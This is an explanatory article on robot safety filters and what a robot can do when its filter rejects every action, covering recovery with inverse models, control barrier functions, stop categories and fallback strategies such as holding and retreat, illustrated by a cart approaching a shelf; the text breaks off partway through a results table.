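# What a robot should do when its safety filter rejects every action: recovery to a safe state with an inverse model

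## Safety filters, forward models and inverse models

A safety filter is a part of a robot's control software that checks each proposed action before the motors carry it out. It replaces any action it predicts will break a safety constraint, such as a minimum distance from people or a maximum contact force. Engineers add a filter when they cannot guarantee that the robot's main controller is safe. For example, many robots now run vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which are large learned models that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into movements. These policies offer no guarantee about what the movements will do.

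Sometimes the filter rejects every proposed action. The robot may be rolling, balancing or holding something hot, and its motors still need a command. It can stop, or it can steer back to a safe state. One tool for steering back is an inverse model, which computes the action that leads from the present state to a chosen one.

### The cart and the shelf

A cart rolls in a straight line towards a shelf. It must stay at least 0.50 m from the shelf, and it can accelerate at up to 0.4 m/s² in either direction, which also limits how hard it can brake. The calculations in later sections use the same cart.

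A vehicle driving toward a wall is a common example in the field. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) uses a cart that must keep its distance from a wall, and the dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) uses a braking robot. In both, a vehicle moving at speed v with maximum deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. The cart needs about 0.11 m at 0.30 m/s and 0.45 m at 0.60 m/s, so doubling the speed quadruples the stopping distance. If it is moving at 0.60 m/s with 0.15 m left before the 0.50 m line, it will cross the line whatever the software computes, because replanning cannot increase the maximum deceleration.

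### One cycle of the control loop

A robot's controller runs many cycles each second. In each cycle, the software first uses sensor readings to estimate where things are and how fast they are moving. The nominal policy, the controller that does the task, then proposes an action or an action chunk, which is a short sequence of actions issued together. VLA policies usually produce chunks, and the robot carries out part of one before it asks for another. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning-based robotics, reports that one such policy, π0, predicts 50 actions at a time and replans after 16 of them at 20 actions a second, or after 25 at 50 a second. The robot therefore acts on old images for 0.8 or 0.5 seconds, unless a faster component interrupts it.

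The filter sits between the proposed action and the motors. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review proposing a common scheme for the many filter designs, divides the filter's work into monitoring, which checks whether the proposed action is dangerous, and intervention, which changes the command if it is. Many monitors use a forward model to predict the states that would follow from the action, then test those states against the constraints. The filter then passes the action unchanged, alters it, or replaces it with another.

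Suppose the cart is 0.70 m from the shelf, moving towards it at 0.30 m/s, and the nominal policy outputs an acceleration of 0.2 m/s² for half a second. The forward model predicts that the cart will then be 0.525 m from the shelf, moving at 0.40 m/s. That position is still allowed, but the cart would need another 0.20 m to stop. It would end up about 0.33 m from the shelf, which is too close, so the filter rejects the action. A filter that alters actions would choose the nearest acceptable command, here braking at about 0.14 m/s², while one that replaces them would switch to a prepared manoeuvre, such as braking at the full 0.4 m/s².

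*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three filters that rely on a backup policy, a simple controller designed in advance to bring the robot to safety. The backup control barrier function solves a small optimisation problem at every step to find the input closest to the nominal policy's that satisfies the safety conditions. Model predictive shielding instead accepts or rejects the nominal policy's input. It simulates the nominal policy for one control interval and the backup policy after that. If the simulated run breaks a constraint or fails to end in a safe state, the backup policy takes over immediately. Gatekeeper runs the same test but searches for the latest moment at which switching to the backup policy would still keep the robot safe, so it interrupts the task less often.

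Some safety filters choose from a list of candidate actions. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, describe a system that generates 8 or 16 candidate action chunks from a VLA policy, a planner and a library of stock movements. A learned forward model predicts the consequences of each chunk up to two seconds ahead and scores it for risk and progress. A separate, fixed rule, based on the robot's known geometry and braking limits, rejects every inadmissible candidate, and the robot starts the best-scoring one that remains. The learned scores can reorder the admissible candidates but cannot readmit a rejected one. This seems sensible, because the learned predictor still missed 14% of collisions in simulated tests.

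### States, safe states and recoverable states

The *state* is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next. The cart's state is two numbers, its distance from the shelf and its speed. Distance alone is not enough to predict the cart's motion, because a cart 0.60 m from the shelf could be standing still or moving fast. A cart with a tall, swaying load would need more numbers.

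A *safe set* is a set of states in which the constraints hold and from which some controller can keep them holding. Hsu and colleagues illustrate the second condition with a drone that has not hit anything but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. Its state meets the constraints but is unsafe, and roboticists call such states "inevitable collision states". The cart's constraint is to stay at least 0.50 m from the shelf, but its safe set is smaller because it also needs room to stop. While the cart moves towards the shelf at speed v, the distance has to be at least 0.50 m plus the stopping distance v²/0.8. At 0.30 m/s, the total is about 0.61 m.

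Terminology varies in the literature. Kim and colleagues use "safe set" for all the states in which the constraints currently hold, which Hsu and colleagues call the constraint set. This report uses "safe set" in a narrower sense than Kim and colleagues do.

A *recoverable state* is one from which some permitted sequence of actions reaches the safe set without causing harm. For example, the cart at 0.60 m and 0.30 m/s is just outside the safe set, but its state is recoverable. Full braking stops it at about 0.49 m, where it breaks the clearance rule by about a centimetre without touching anything, and it can then reverse into the safe set. At 1.00 m and 1.0 m/s, the cart is farther from the shelf, but its state is not recoverable because it needs 1.25 m to stop and will hit the shelf.

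Formal definitions are usually stricter. Kim and colleagues count a state as recoverable only if the constraints hold throughout the return, which would exclude the cart that strays over the line. They also define a state as recoverable under a particular policy, meaning that the policy brings the robot to a known safe region by a deadline. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) uses the same idea to decide which actions to accept. An action passes if it leads to a state that is recoverable under the backup policy, and otherwise the backup policy runs.

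Tying the term to one policy makes it possible to check by simulating that policy, but it also excludes some states from which the robot could recover. A backup policy that only brakes at 0.2 m/s² would fail from many positions where using the cart's full 0.4 m/s² would succeed, and a filter that relies on the weaker policy would treat those positions as unrecoverable. Much of the case for computing a way back on the spot is that the robot may be physically able to recover from states where a prepared manoeuvre would fail.

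### Forward and inverse models

A *forward model* predicts the next state from the current state and an action. For example, given a cart at 1.00 m moving at 0.30 m/s and half a second of full braking, it predicts that the cart will be at 0.90 m moving at 0.10 m/s. School physics is enough for this prediction. Nobody can write down the complete equations for an arm reaching among dishes, so engineers train a model on recorded experience. A learned forward model is also called a world model, often when it predicts from camera images.

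An *inverse model* takes the present state and a desired state and gives the action that leads from one to the other. For a cart at 1.00 m and 0.30 m/s, with a desired state of 0.90 m and 0.10 m/s half a second later, it gives full braking. Robotics has long used a version of this called inverse dynamics, which *CF-JEPA* (2026), a paper on world models, defines as computing the forces or torques that produce a given trajectory. Machine learning has extended the idea to inferring which actions produced the events in a video.

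The inverse question can have many correct answers, whereas forward prediction has one, or at worst a spread around one. For example, an arm with more joints than it needs can put its hand in the same place with the elbow high or low. The accuracy of an inverse model also depends heavily on how fully the target is specified. Cibula, Kerzel and Farkaš (2024), in *Learning Low-Level Causal Relations using a Simulated Robotic Arm*, trained both kinds of model on 500,000 random movements of a simulated seven-joint arm. When their inverse model received the complete next state, including joint angles, its average error was about 0.0003 radians. When it received only the target position of the hand, the error rose to about 0.05 radians (three degrees) per joint. Averaging over many correct answers may account for part of that increase.

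The inverse question can also have no answer. If the cart is at 1.00 m and moving at 0.30 m/s, no permitted action can bring it to a standstill at 1.00 m, because it rolls some distance while it brakes. A trained network will still output a number. Methods for building an inverse model and detecting such false answers are covered later.

### When nothing passes

An *infeasible decision* occurs when the filter rejects every candidate action. Hsu and colleagues describe a perfect filter that overrides the nominal policy only when an action would take the robot out of the largest possible safe set. Every state in that set has a safe action by definition, so a robot that starts inside with a correct model stays inside and never faces an infeasible decision. But their guarantee covers only states that have a safe action. Real robots do reach other states, because their filters use approximate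 models and short lists of candidates, and because people move shelves.

When the filter rejects every action, the robot still does something. Depending on how the engineers wired the system, the motors repeat the last command, receive a zero, or lose power. A cart that takes acceleration commands keeps its present speed when it receives a zero, so a cart heading for the shelf at 0.30 m/s keeps heading for it. An arm that takes torque commands sags under its own weight, along with whatever it is holding. If the program only logs a warning and waits for the next cycle, the robot therefore carries out a default action, which was probably chosen without these situations in mind.

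A deliberate stop does not always solve the problem either. Gao and colleagues point out that freezing a legged robot in mid-stride may make it fall. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which proposes a framework for judging when robots deserve trust, explains that whether an immediate stop is safe depends on the robot's task and body. It may suit a stationary arm but can be unsafe for a robot that is balancing, carrying a person, or holding a hot or fragile object. Such a robot may first need to retreat under control, set the object down or steady itself.

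So the designer has to decide in advance what the robot does when the filter rejects every action. This prepared response is called the *fallback*. Zhong and colleagues define theirs as four ordered steps: stop, go back to a recent state that still had admissible candidates, search again with more candidates, and call a human. The second step is a *recovery*, a fallback that actively moves the robot back to the safe set.

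### Safe again, but not ready to continue

Gao and colleagues distinguish three outcomes that are often called "recovery". Safe-state recovery removes the immediate hazard, task recovery restores the conditions under which the robot can reach its goal, and task resumption is the continuation of the work. Achieving one does not guarantee the next, so a robot can return to safety and still be unable to do its job.

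In their example, a robot is carrying a mug when the filter blocks its way into a restricted area. The robot may be able to deal with the hazard by resting the mug on a suitable surface within reach. Before it proposes another movement, someone or something has to check that the area is clear, that the mug is standing firmly and that the goal still makes sense. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also calls for the task's preconditions to be restored before normal operation resumes, and it gives a separate part of the system the authority to resume.

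The distinction matters for inverse models because a recovery aims at a state, and what the robot recovers depends on what its designers included in that state. Suppose a mug full of coffee tips over as the robot sets it down. If the inverse model uses only joint angles, it can return the arm to its exact earlier position while the mug stays on its side. If the state also includes the mug's position and tilt, the robot can detect that the mug has tipped and may be able to stand it up again, but none of the arm's available movements will put the coffee back.

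## Why a filter can reject every action

When a filter rejects every candidate, it has no action to pass on. This can happen for several reasons, and a remedy that works for one can be useless for another. Every possible action may lead to harm. A safe action may exist but be missing from the candidates. The filter's rule may be impossible to satisfy from the present state, even though some actions are clearly better than others. Or the prediction may be wrong, so that the filter rejects actions that would have done no harm.

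### No safe action exists

At 1.00 m from the shelf and 1.0 m/s, the cart needs 1.25 m to stop, so the filter correctly rejects every command. Some commands are still less harmful than others, and the robot needs the least harmful one. If the cart brakes fully, it reaches the shelf at about 0.45 m/s, with a fifth of the kinetic energy it would have had without braking. It would have been better still for the filter to intervene three-quarters of a second earlier, at 1.75 m, when full braking would have stopped the cart at the 0.50 m line.

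*Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024), a paper on aircraft flying close to mountains, points out that a single collision-free path is enough to show that a state is not an inevitable collision state. Rejecting 16 or 64 candidates therefore shows only that those candidates fail, since an untested path could still be collision-free.

For the cart, one calculation shows whether a safe action remains, because nothing stops it sooner than full braking. Most robots have no such obvious best action. An exact answer requires computing, for every state, whether any sequence of actions avoids harm. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* puts the limit of the standard grid-based method at roughly five or six state variables. An arm with seven joints has 14, one angle and one speed per joint, not counting the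 objects around it. Engineers can rarely prove that such a robot has no safe action left, so they have good reason to look for the other causes first.

### A safe action exists, but not among the candidates

A filter that chooses from a list of candidate actions can do no better than the best one on the list. VLA policies usually sample these candidates by running the same network several times on the same images with different random numbers. The resulting action chunks tend to be similar, so if one would knock over a bowl, the others may too.

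*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) measured how often a filter rejects every action for simulated robot arms. Bolla used the simulator itself as the forward model to rule out prediction errors. At each decision, the filter saves the simulator's exact state, simulates a candidate half-second chunk of actions, counts the violations and restores the state. The robot carries out half of a chunk before the next decision. An episode counts as unsafe if the robot pushes an object that is not part of the task by more than 5 mm, exceeds a contact force of 200 N, hits itself, or tilts a carried object by more than 15° (30° in one set of tasks).

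The filter first simulates the nominal chunk, which is the one the policy would have executed without the filter. If that chunk is unsafe, the filter simulates 15 more sampled chunks and runs the one with the fewest predicted violations. If all 16 chunks are unsafe, it also simulates two short fallback movements. One lifts the hand by about 2 cm, and the other lifts it and moves it about 1.2 cm away from the nearest object that is not the target. The robot runs one of these movements only if the simulator predicts fewer violations for it than for the 16 chunks.

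Most of the detailed results are for the VLA policy π0.5 on two sets of manipulation tasks, LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-10. When the nominal action chunk was unsafe, the policy produced no safe chunk in 64 samples 43% of the time on LIBERO-Spatial and 44% of the time on LIBERO-10. Increasing the number of samples from 16 to 64 reduced the number of decisions with no safe chunk by only a quarter.

Bolla then tried several ways out of 106 decisions at which all 16 candidates were unsafe. Moving the arm before trying again worked best and resolved 76% of them, while keeping it still resolved 66%. Waiting for the objects to settle helped in 46% of cases and a pause at zero velocity in 42%, but new samples helped in only 6%. In a related test on 171 decisions at which 64 samples had failed, small systematic edits to the nominal chunk resolved 76.6%, while another 64 samples resolved 6.4%. So in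 about three-quarters of these cases the robot had a way out, often close to what the policy had proposed, but more sampling seldom found it. The remaining quarter may have had no way out, or may have needed a movement that Bolla did not try.

This suggests taking some candidates from a different source, which can be simple. With π0.5, the full filter raised the share of safe episodes by 11.5 percentage points on LIBERO-Spatial and from 70.5% to 94.0% on LIBERO-10. Bolla also ran each half of the filter alone and found that two hand-written lifts of 2 cm improved safety more than 15 extra samples from the large learned policy. With ranking only, the filter chose among the policy's samples and had no fallback movements. It fell short of the full filter by 5.8 points on LIBERO-Spatial and 9.5 on LIBERO-10. With fallbacks only, the filter tried the two lifts whenever the nominal chunk was unsafe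 and did not use the other samples. It came within 0.8 and 3.5 points of the full filter, differences small enough to be chance.

The lifts reduce task completion. On LIBERO-10, the fallbacks-only version completed 7.0 percentage points fewer tasks than the unfiltered policy, while the full filter completed 5.0 points fewer. The full filter used both lifts and switches to other samples from the policy. Of the 46 episodes it made safe on LIBERO-Spatial, 41 included at least one switch. Replacing the lifts with the more sophisticated systematic edits made no detectable difference to the safety rate, which changed by −1.0 points over 100 pairs of episodes. However, the filter was already at 93% and had little room to improve.

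All of this happened in simulation, and Bolla compared the two halves only for π0.5. The filter is far too slow for a real robot, which needs a new decision every 0.25 seconds. When the nominal chunk was unsafe, the filter took 5 to 8 seconds on average. Outside simulation, nobody can save a kitchen's exact state and restore it after each trial.

The filter can also cause the shortage of good candidates. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that a corrected action may never appear in the policy's training demonstrations. Carrying it out takes the robot to a state unlike those in the training data, where the policy's next proposals become unreliable. After several successful interventions in a row, the filter could therefore reject every action the policy proposes. The paper's remedy is to collect more varied demonstrations, so that the policy is trained on states like these.

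A filter can reject every action because the candidates include no good one or because the check wrongly rejects a good one. These failures look the same from outside but need different fixes. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them in a mathematical analysis of choosing among a VLA policy's candidate actions. When the system replaces the policy's action, the analysis bounds the resulting loss by three terms: good actions that never reached the final list, good actions that the check rejected, and errors in ranking the rest. The paper also defines a "safe dead end" as an action that is harmless now but leaves the policy no chance of finishing the task safely, though another controller might still succeed from the same place. Their system keeps the policy's original action when no candidate survives, a case they acknowledge their bound does not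 cover, so the robot takes that action even if it is a dead end.

### The rule cannot be met from the present state

Suppose the cart is standing still when someone pushes the shelf to within 0.40 m of it. The cart now breaks its 0.50 m rule and should back away. But suppose the filter accepts an action only if the cart will be at least 0.50 m from the shelf half a second later. Accelerating away at the full 0.4 m/s², the cart covers 0.05 m in that time and is then 0.45 m from the shelf. Every action therefore fails the test, including the best one, and testing more candidates would not help.

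A filter that looked one second ahead and checked only the final state would let the cart back away, because the cart would cross back over the line after about 0.7 seconds. But many filters check every state along the way, beginning with the present one. The present state is already unsafe, so these filters reject every action no matter how far ahead they predict.

*Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) analyses this problem for predictive safety filters. At every step, such a filter plans a short sequence of actions that respects the constraints throughout and ends in a known safe set. Normally, one successful plan guarantees the next, because the filter can reuse the rest of the old plan and add a safe action at the end. This guarantee does not hold if the robot starts outside the constraints or an unexpected disturbance pushes it outside them. A follow-up,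 *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024), concludes that practical systems therefore need a recovery mechanism.

The filter needs a rule that favors actions that reduce a safety violation. The cart is 0.10 m short of its required distance. Standing still leaves the shortfall unchanged, driving forward increases it, and half a second of full reverse halves it. If the filter ranks actions by how much they reduce the shortfall, it backs the cart away.

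A rule of this kind does not automatically bring the robot back. The usual approach is to soften the constraints. The filter first finds the plan whose constraint violations have the smallest total, then allows violations up to those amounts and picks the action closest to the nominal policy's. Wabersich and Zeilinger point out that this always produces an action, but that it is unclear whether the robot ever returns to the region where the original filter works.

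They make the constraints slightly stricter with each further step of the plan and penalize the planned final state based on how far it lies outside the known safe set. They prove that, with these changes, the smallest achievable violation shrinks from one step to the next, provided the model is correct and the robot starts within a certain region. They demonstrate the method in simulation on a simple two-dimensional system and a vehicle.

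### Control barrier functions and the slack variable

Control barrier functions also reward improvement, but they work one instant at a time and need no plan. A barrier function h(x) assigns a number to each state x. The number is positive inside the set where the designer wants to keep the robot, zero at its edge and negative outside. At each moment the filter takes the nominal policy's command u₀ and solves this problem:

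minimise ½‖u − u₀‖² over all permitted commands u, subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −γ h(x)

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes under the command u, and γ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. Inside the set, h may fall, but the fastest fall allowed slows as the robot nears the edge and reaches zero there. Outside the set, h must rise. *V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) notes that a controller that satisfies the condition therefore also draws a robot that starts outside the set back towards it. For many robots ḣ depends linearly on u, so the problem is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve many times a second.

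For the cart, let d be the distance to the shelf in metres, v the speed towards it and a the acceleration towards it. A simple choice is h = 2(d − 0.50) − v. To keep h at or above zero, a cart 0.10 m outside the 0.50 m limit must approach at no more than 0.20 m/s. With γ = 1, the condition becomes a ≤ h − 2v. When the cart is stationary at 0.40 m, h is −0.2, so the filter requires an acceleration of at least 0.2 m/s² away from the shelf. The cart can accelerate that much, so it backs away, whereas the half-second test rejected every action.

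When the cart is at 0.65 m and moving towards the shelf at 0.30 m/s, h is zero and the condition requires braking at 0.6 m/s² or more. The cart can brake at only 0.4 m/s², so the quadratic program has no solution and the filter returns no command. Yet full braking would stop the cart safely at about 0.54 m, before it crosses the line. The filter fails because the barrier function does not account for how hard the cart can brake. Changing γ cannot help, because γ multiplies h, which is zero.

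In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) show how to find such conflicts before the robot runs. One of their examples, a system much like the cart, has a state that requires an input of at least 2.6 when the limit is 2. For linear systems with straight-edged constraints, they give a test for whether increasing a constant like γ can remove a conflict or the barriers must be redesigned. In the example, they redesigned the barriers to protect a smaller set of states, which excludes the state that needs 2.6. They then calculated the smallest constant that works throughout that set (7/19, or about 0.37) and chose 0.4.

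For the cart, a better barrier function subtracts the true braking distance, which gives h = d − 0.50 − v²/0.8. Full braking keeps h constant, so the condition always has a solution inside the safe set. At 0.60 m and 0.30 m/s, however, the cart is just outside the safe set, and the condition requires h to rise immediately. The cart can't do this while it is still rolling forward, because even full braking only keeps h from falling. So a barrier function that guarantees a solution everywhere inside the safe set can still leave the filter with no acceptable action as soon as something pushes the robot out.

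If a filter has a single barrier condition and each actuator has its own limits, it can check whether any command satisfies the condition with one line of arithmetic. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) sets each actuator to whichever limit helps the condition most. If that combination doesn't satisfy the condition, no command can. For the cart at 0.65 m, the condition requires 0.6, but the best command provides only 0.4.

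The check also guards against false alarms, because a general-purpose solver sometimes fails on a problem that has a solution. In the authors' benchmark, one standard solver failed on 7 of 1,920 solvable problems, all close to the actuators' limits. The authors' algorithm solved all 1,920 and correctly recognised the 640 unsolvable ones. They suggest the most helpful combination of limits as a possible fallback when rounding errors leave the answer in doubt. For the cart, that combination is full braking, which is also the right response here.

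In practice, engineers usually avoid the empty answer by adding a *slack variable*, an extra number s ≥ 0 that measures how far the filter may relax the condition:

minimise ½‖u − u₀‖² + ρs² over all permitted u and s ≥ 0, subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −γ h(x) − s

This problem always has a solution, since a large enough s makes any command acceptable. The weight ρ sets how heavily relaxing the condition is penalised. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses slack in a driving filter because of actuator limits, and notes that increasing the weight shifts the balance from performance towards safety.

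The choice of ρ can change how hard the robot brakes. Suppose the filter uses the simple barrier function, the cart is at 0.65 m and moving at 0.30 m/s, and the nominal policy would keep that speed. With ρ = 1 or more, the filter brakes at the full 0.4 m/s². With ρ = 0.1, it brakes at only 0.1 m/s², because a large slack is penalized less than a large departure from the nominal command.

The slack can be positive even when some command satisfies the original condition, as *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* points out. Whenever the condition forces a change to the nominal command, the optimisation generally leaves a little slack, because the penalty for a small violation is small. At 0.70 m and 0.20 m/s, for instance, the original condition requires braking at 0.2 m/s², which the cart can easily do. With ρ = 1, the relaxed filter brakes at only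 0.13 m/s² and leaves a slack of 0.07. The guarantee that the robot stays inside the set holds only while the slack is zero. To find out whether a decision was infeasible, a designer needs a direct check like the one Autenrieb and colleagues describe.

### The prediction is wrong or too cautious

A filter can also reject safe actions because it cannot distinguish them from dangerous ones. Many recent filters use camera images instead of measured positions and speeds. A neural network called an encoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers, the *latent*, which the filter uses to evaluate actions. If the encoder leaves out an obstacle, two scenes that differ only in where the obstacle stands produce the same latent, so the filter must accept or reject a given action in both. If its designers built it to avoid accepting unsafe actions, it will reject an action that is unsafe in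 one scene even when the robot is in the other, where the action is safe.

Mootz and colleagues measure how much of this caution is unavoidable given the latent. They group recorded actions with known outcomes into cells with similar latents and similar actions. The *overlap* is the share of all safe actions that are in a cell with at least one unsafe action. If 40 of 100 safe actions are in such cells, the overlap is 40%. A filter that accepts or rejects each cell as a whole must then reject at least those 40 to avoid accepting any of the recorded unsafe actions.

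They tested three filter designs in a simulated maze, where a planner steers a ball to a goal past a block that appears only in the camera image. They used recorded unsafe actions to set each filter's threshold so that the filter would accept a new unsafe action at most 2% of the time. When a filter rejects an action, the ball brakes.

| Where the filter's latent comes from | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Ball stopped short of the goal |
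|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's world model, unchanged | 96–97% | 30% | 39% | 61% |
| A world model also trained on safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 32% | 68% |
| A separate encoder for safety | 44–46% | 16% | 72% | 22% |

The world model's encoder had left the block out of its encoding. Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes in which moving the block turned a safe action into an unsafe one, and the filter on the unchanged world model gave the same output for both scenes in every pair. The filter with its own encoder distinguished the scenes in 86% of the pairs. With that filter, the planner reached as many goals as it did with no filter, while wall contacts fell from 37% of episodes to 6% and block contacts from 11% to 1%.

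Loosening the threshold is a poor substitute for a better encoder. When the threshold let through 20% of unsafe actions, all three filters rejected only about 4% of safe ones, but few people would want a robot whose filter misses that many unsafe actions. These results come from one maze and one world model, and each filter judged a single action at a time. Still, a filter that rejects a third of all safe actions is much more likely to reject every action on a short list than one that rejects a sixth.

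A filter's output can also depend more on the situation than on the action. Bolla trained six safety critics, which are learned functions that estimate how likely an action is to lead to harm, on simulator results for all 16 candidate actions at 46,202 decisions. The usual score for such a critic is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen unsafe case as more dangerous than a randomly chosen safe one, where 0.5 is guessing. Across all decisions, the five critics that received the candidate action scored between 0.78 and 0.86, and the sixth, which received only the state, scored 0.86. Among the 16 candidates at a single decision, the first five scored only 0.55 to 0.56.

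These critics had learned to recognise dangerous moments but had learned very little about which actions were dangerous. A filter that rejected every action above a fixed risk score would therefore tend to pass or reject all the candidates together, even when some were safe. Bolla suspects that the training data are part of the cause, because only 1,641 of the 46,202 decisions had both safe and unsafe candidates.

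Even a perfect forward model makes wrong predictions if it starts from the wrong state. If an object seems a few millimetres closer than it is, the model can predict a collision for a harmless movement, and if the object seems farther away, the model can miss a real collision. Bolla shifted the objects in the simulator by small random amounts before each prediction. A median error of 3.18 mm removed 70% of the filter's safety gain on LIBERO-Spatial and 34% on LIBERO-10. The filter's choice between candidates degraded first. In a separate test on recorded LIBERO-Spatial decisions, with a median error of 2.35 mm, the filter still recognised unsafe nominal chunks well, but it picked a safe replacement only 61% of the time, down from 100% and compared with 28% for guessing.

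Part of the loss came from how the filter handles constraints that the robot has already broken. Bolla's filter counts only new violations, which prevents the trap of the cart at 0.40 m, where an existing violation causes every action to be rejected. But when a position error makes an object appear to have moved more than 5 mm already, the filter treats that constraint as broken and gives no warning if the robot then pushes the object. With positions from a camera-based estimator, this happened at 25% of decisions, even though the estimator's median error on objects outside the task was only 0.56 mm. Its errors on the objects the robot was handling were larger, with one in ten above 19 mm. A filter could probably avoid the trap without switching off the check by comparing how much each candidate action would increase or reduce an existing violation.

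## Stopping, holding and other fallbacks without an inverse model

When the filter rejects every action, the robot needs a fallback, whatever caused the rejection. The simplest fallbacks need almost no information. Cutting the power needs none, so it can still work when the cameras, models and main computer have all failed. Fallbacks that respond to the situation can do better, but they rely on the same sensors and models that may have caused the rejection.

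### Cutting power and controlled braking

Machine-safety standards classify stops by what happens to the power. *Stop Categories*, a page from the manual of the robot maker Universal Robots, lists the three categories in IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. A category 0 stop removes the power immediately. A category 1 stop halts the robot under control and then removes the power. A category 2 stop also halts the robot under control but leaves the power on.

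In a category 0 stop, each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on the path while slowing, which is safer if the path is clear and the space beside it is not. But a category 1 stop needs working motors and a controller that can track each joint's speed. The company's robots use category 0 when they exceed a safety limit or when the safety-related part of the control system has a fault.

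Neither stop depends on what is ahead of the cart. If the cart brakes only with its motors, cutting the power lets it coast until friction stops it, possibly well past the 0.50 m line.

### When stopping causes harm

Machines that hold something up are the main exceptions to engineers' common assumption that a machine without power is safe. *Safe drive controls with frequency converters* (Apfeld, Zilligen and Köhler, 2014), a report from the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, makes this assumption for its example circuits but deals separately with machines for which it may not hold.

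DGUV's *Gravity-loaded axes* (2021), guidance from the same insurers, covers robots and machine tools that lift heavy parts such as engines. When such a machine stands still, usually only the brake inside the drive motor holds the load. Wear or oil can weaken this brake until the load sinks or falls. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual for US workplace inspectors, warns of a similar problem in hydraulic machines, where an arm can drop on a worker if a leaking line loses pressure.

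DGUV guidance recommends category 1 for emergency stops where the risk assessment permits it, because the motors then do the braking and the brake wears less. Where the design keeps people from standing under the load, the machine can test a single brake automatically, at least every eight hours or once a shift. If the control system detects a brake fault while people have access, the axis must immediately move to a safe position, as far as it still can. The guidance requires this recovery because a load on a faulty brake is more dangerous if it stays still than if it moves to a support.

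Cutting power can also make the robot drop whatever it is holding. In its emergency-stop standard, ISO (1996) required machines to stop without creating additional hazards and noted that equipment such as magnetic chucks, which grip metal parts, may need to keep running. The 2015 edition exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, according to ANSI's *ISO 13850:2015*.

A load hanging from a cable keeps moving after the robot stops. If an overhead crane moving at 0.60 m/s stops instantly, a load on a 1 m cable swings about 0.19 m further. A filter that checks only the crane's own stopping distance would not account for this swing.

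A legged robot can fall for a similar reason. Suppose a walking humanoid locks every joint while one foot is in the air, with its centre of mass 0.8 m above the floor and 0.10 m behind the toes of the standing foot. It then behaves roughly like a rigid pole pivoting on those toes, and it tips over them if its body is moving forward faster than about 0.35 m/s, a slow walk. To stop safely, it has to keep moving long enough to put the other foot down in front.

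Designers can look for such moments before deploying the robot. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026), an article for automation engineers, recommends withdrawing the robot's permission to act at random points in a task and comparing its response with the approved plan.

### Holding position and moving away

A robot holds its position by keeping its motors on and correcting any drift. This requires power and accurate joint measurements but no model of the robot's surroundings. An arm holding its position can support a load that it might drop if it lost power. However, engineers may not use a category 2 stop, which also leaves the motors powered, for an emergency shutdown, according to *Stop Category*, a glossary entry by the sensor maker wenglor.

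Holding can be unsafe, for example when a person may walk into a hot tool or the arm is already pressing someone's hand against a table. It can also leave the robot stuck. If nothing in the scene changes, the nominal policy receives nearly the same images in the next cycle and is likely to output nearly the same actions, which the filter rejects again.

Moving directly away from the hazard changes the situation, but the robot needs to know where the hazard is and whether the space it would move into is free. The cart can reverse from the shelf if nobody is standing behind it. Bolla's short lifts are a simple version of this for arms, which usually have free space above them.

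Retreating is harder when there are several hazards. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) tested filters on simulated arms that had to avoid named objects. When two of these objects were close together, the filter sometimes steered the arm away from one and into the other.

A retreat can also be limited in advance. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) predicts the outcome of each action chunk and retreats if the risk is too high. In simulation, the arm keeps its gripper as it is and backs towards where it started its last accepted chunk. After three rejections in a row, it makes a protective stop. On a real arm, the system reduced hazardous outcomes in 60 staged trials from 43 to 6. This result covers the risk detector and the retreat together, so it does not show how much the retreat contributed.

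### Four fallbacks under one safety rule

*Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of the fallback by changing it while keeping the safety rule fixed. In the simulation, an arm carries a grocery item, standing in for a metal part, past a charged battery. Metal can short-circuit the battery if it touches or nearly touches both terminals at once, but not if it is near only one. The terminals are 50 mm apart and directly on the arm's route, at the height where it carries the item.

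A VLA policy called OpenVLA controls the arm. At each step, the filter predicts where the load will be over the next three steps. Under the main rule, it rejects the proposed movement if the load would come within 20 mm of both terminals. The researchers then tested four responses to a rejection:

- *Holding* cancels the movement of the hand.
- *Retreat* moves the load in the permitted direction that gains the most clearance.
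- *Sampled search* goes through a fixed list of alternatives, starting with those closest to the policy's command, and takes the first one that passes.
- *Barrier projection* looks for the smallest correction that satisfies a condition like that of a control barrier function.

Each version ran in 192 episodes with matching starting conditions. An episode counted as hazardous if the load came within 20 mm of both terminals at any time.

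| Fallback | Tasks completed | Hazardous episodes | Steps at which the filter rejected the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44.8% | 26.9% | – |
| Holding | 14.6% | 3.6% | 20.6% |
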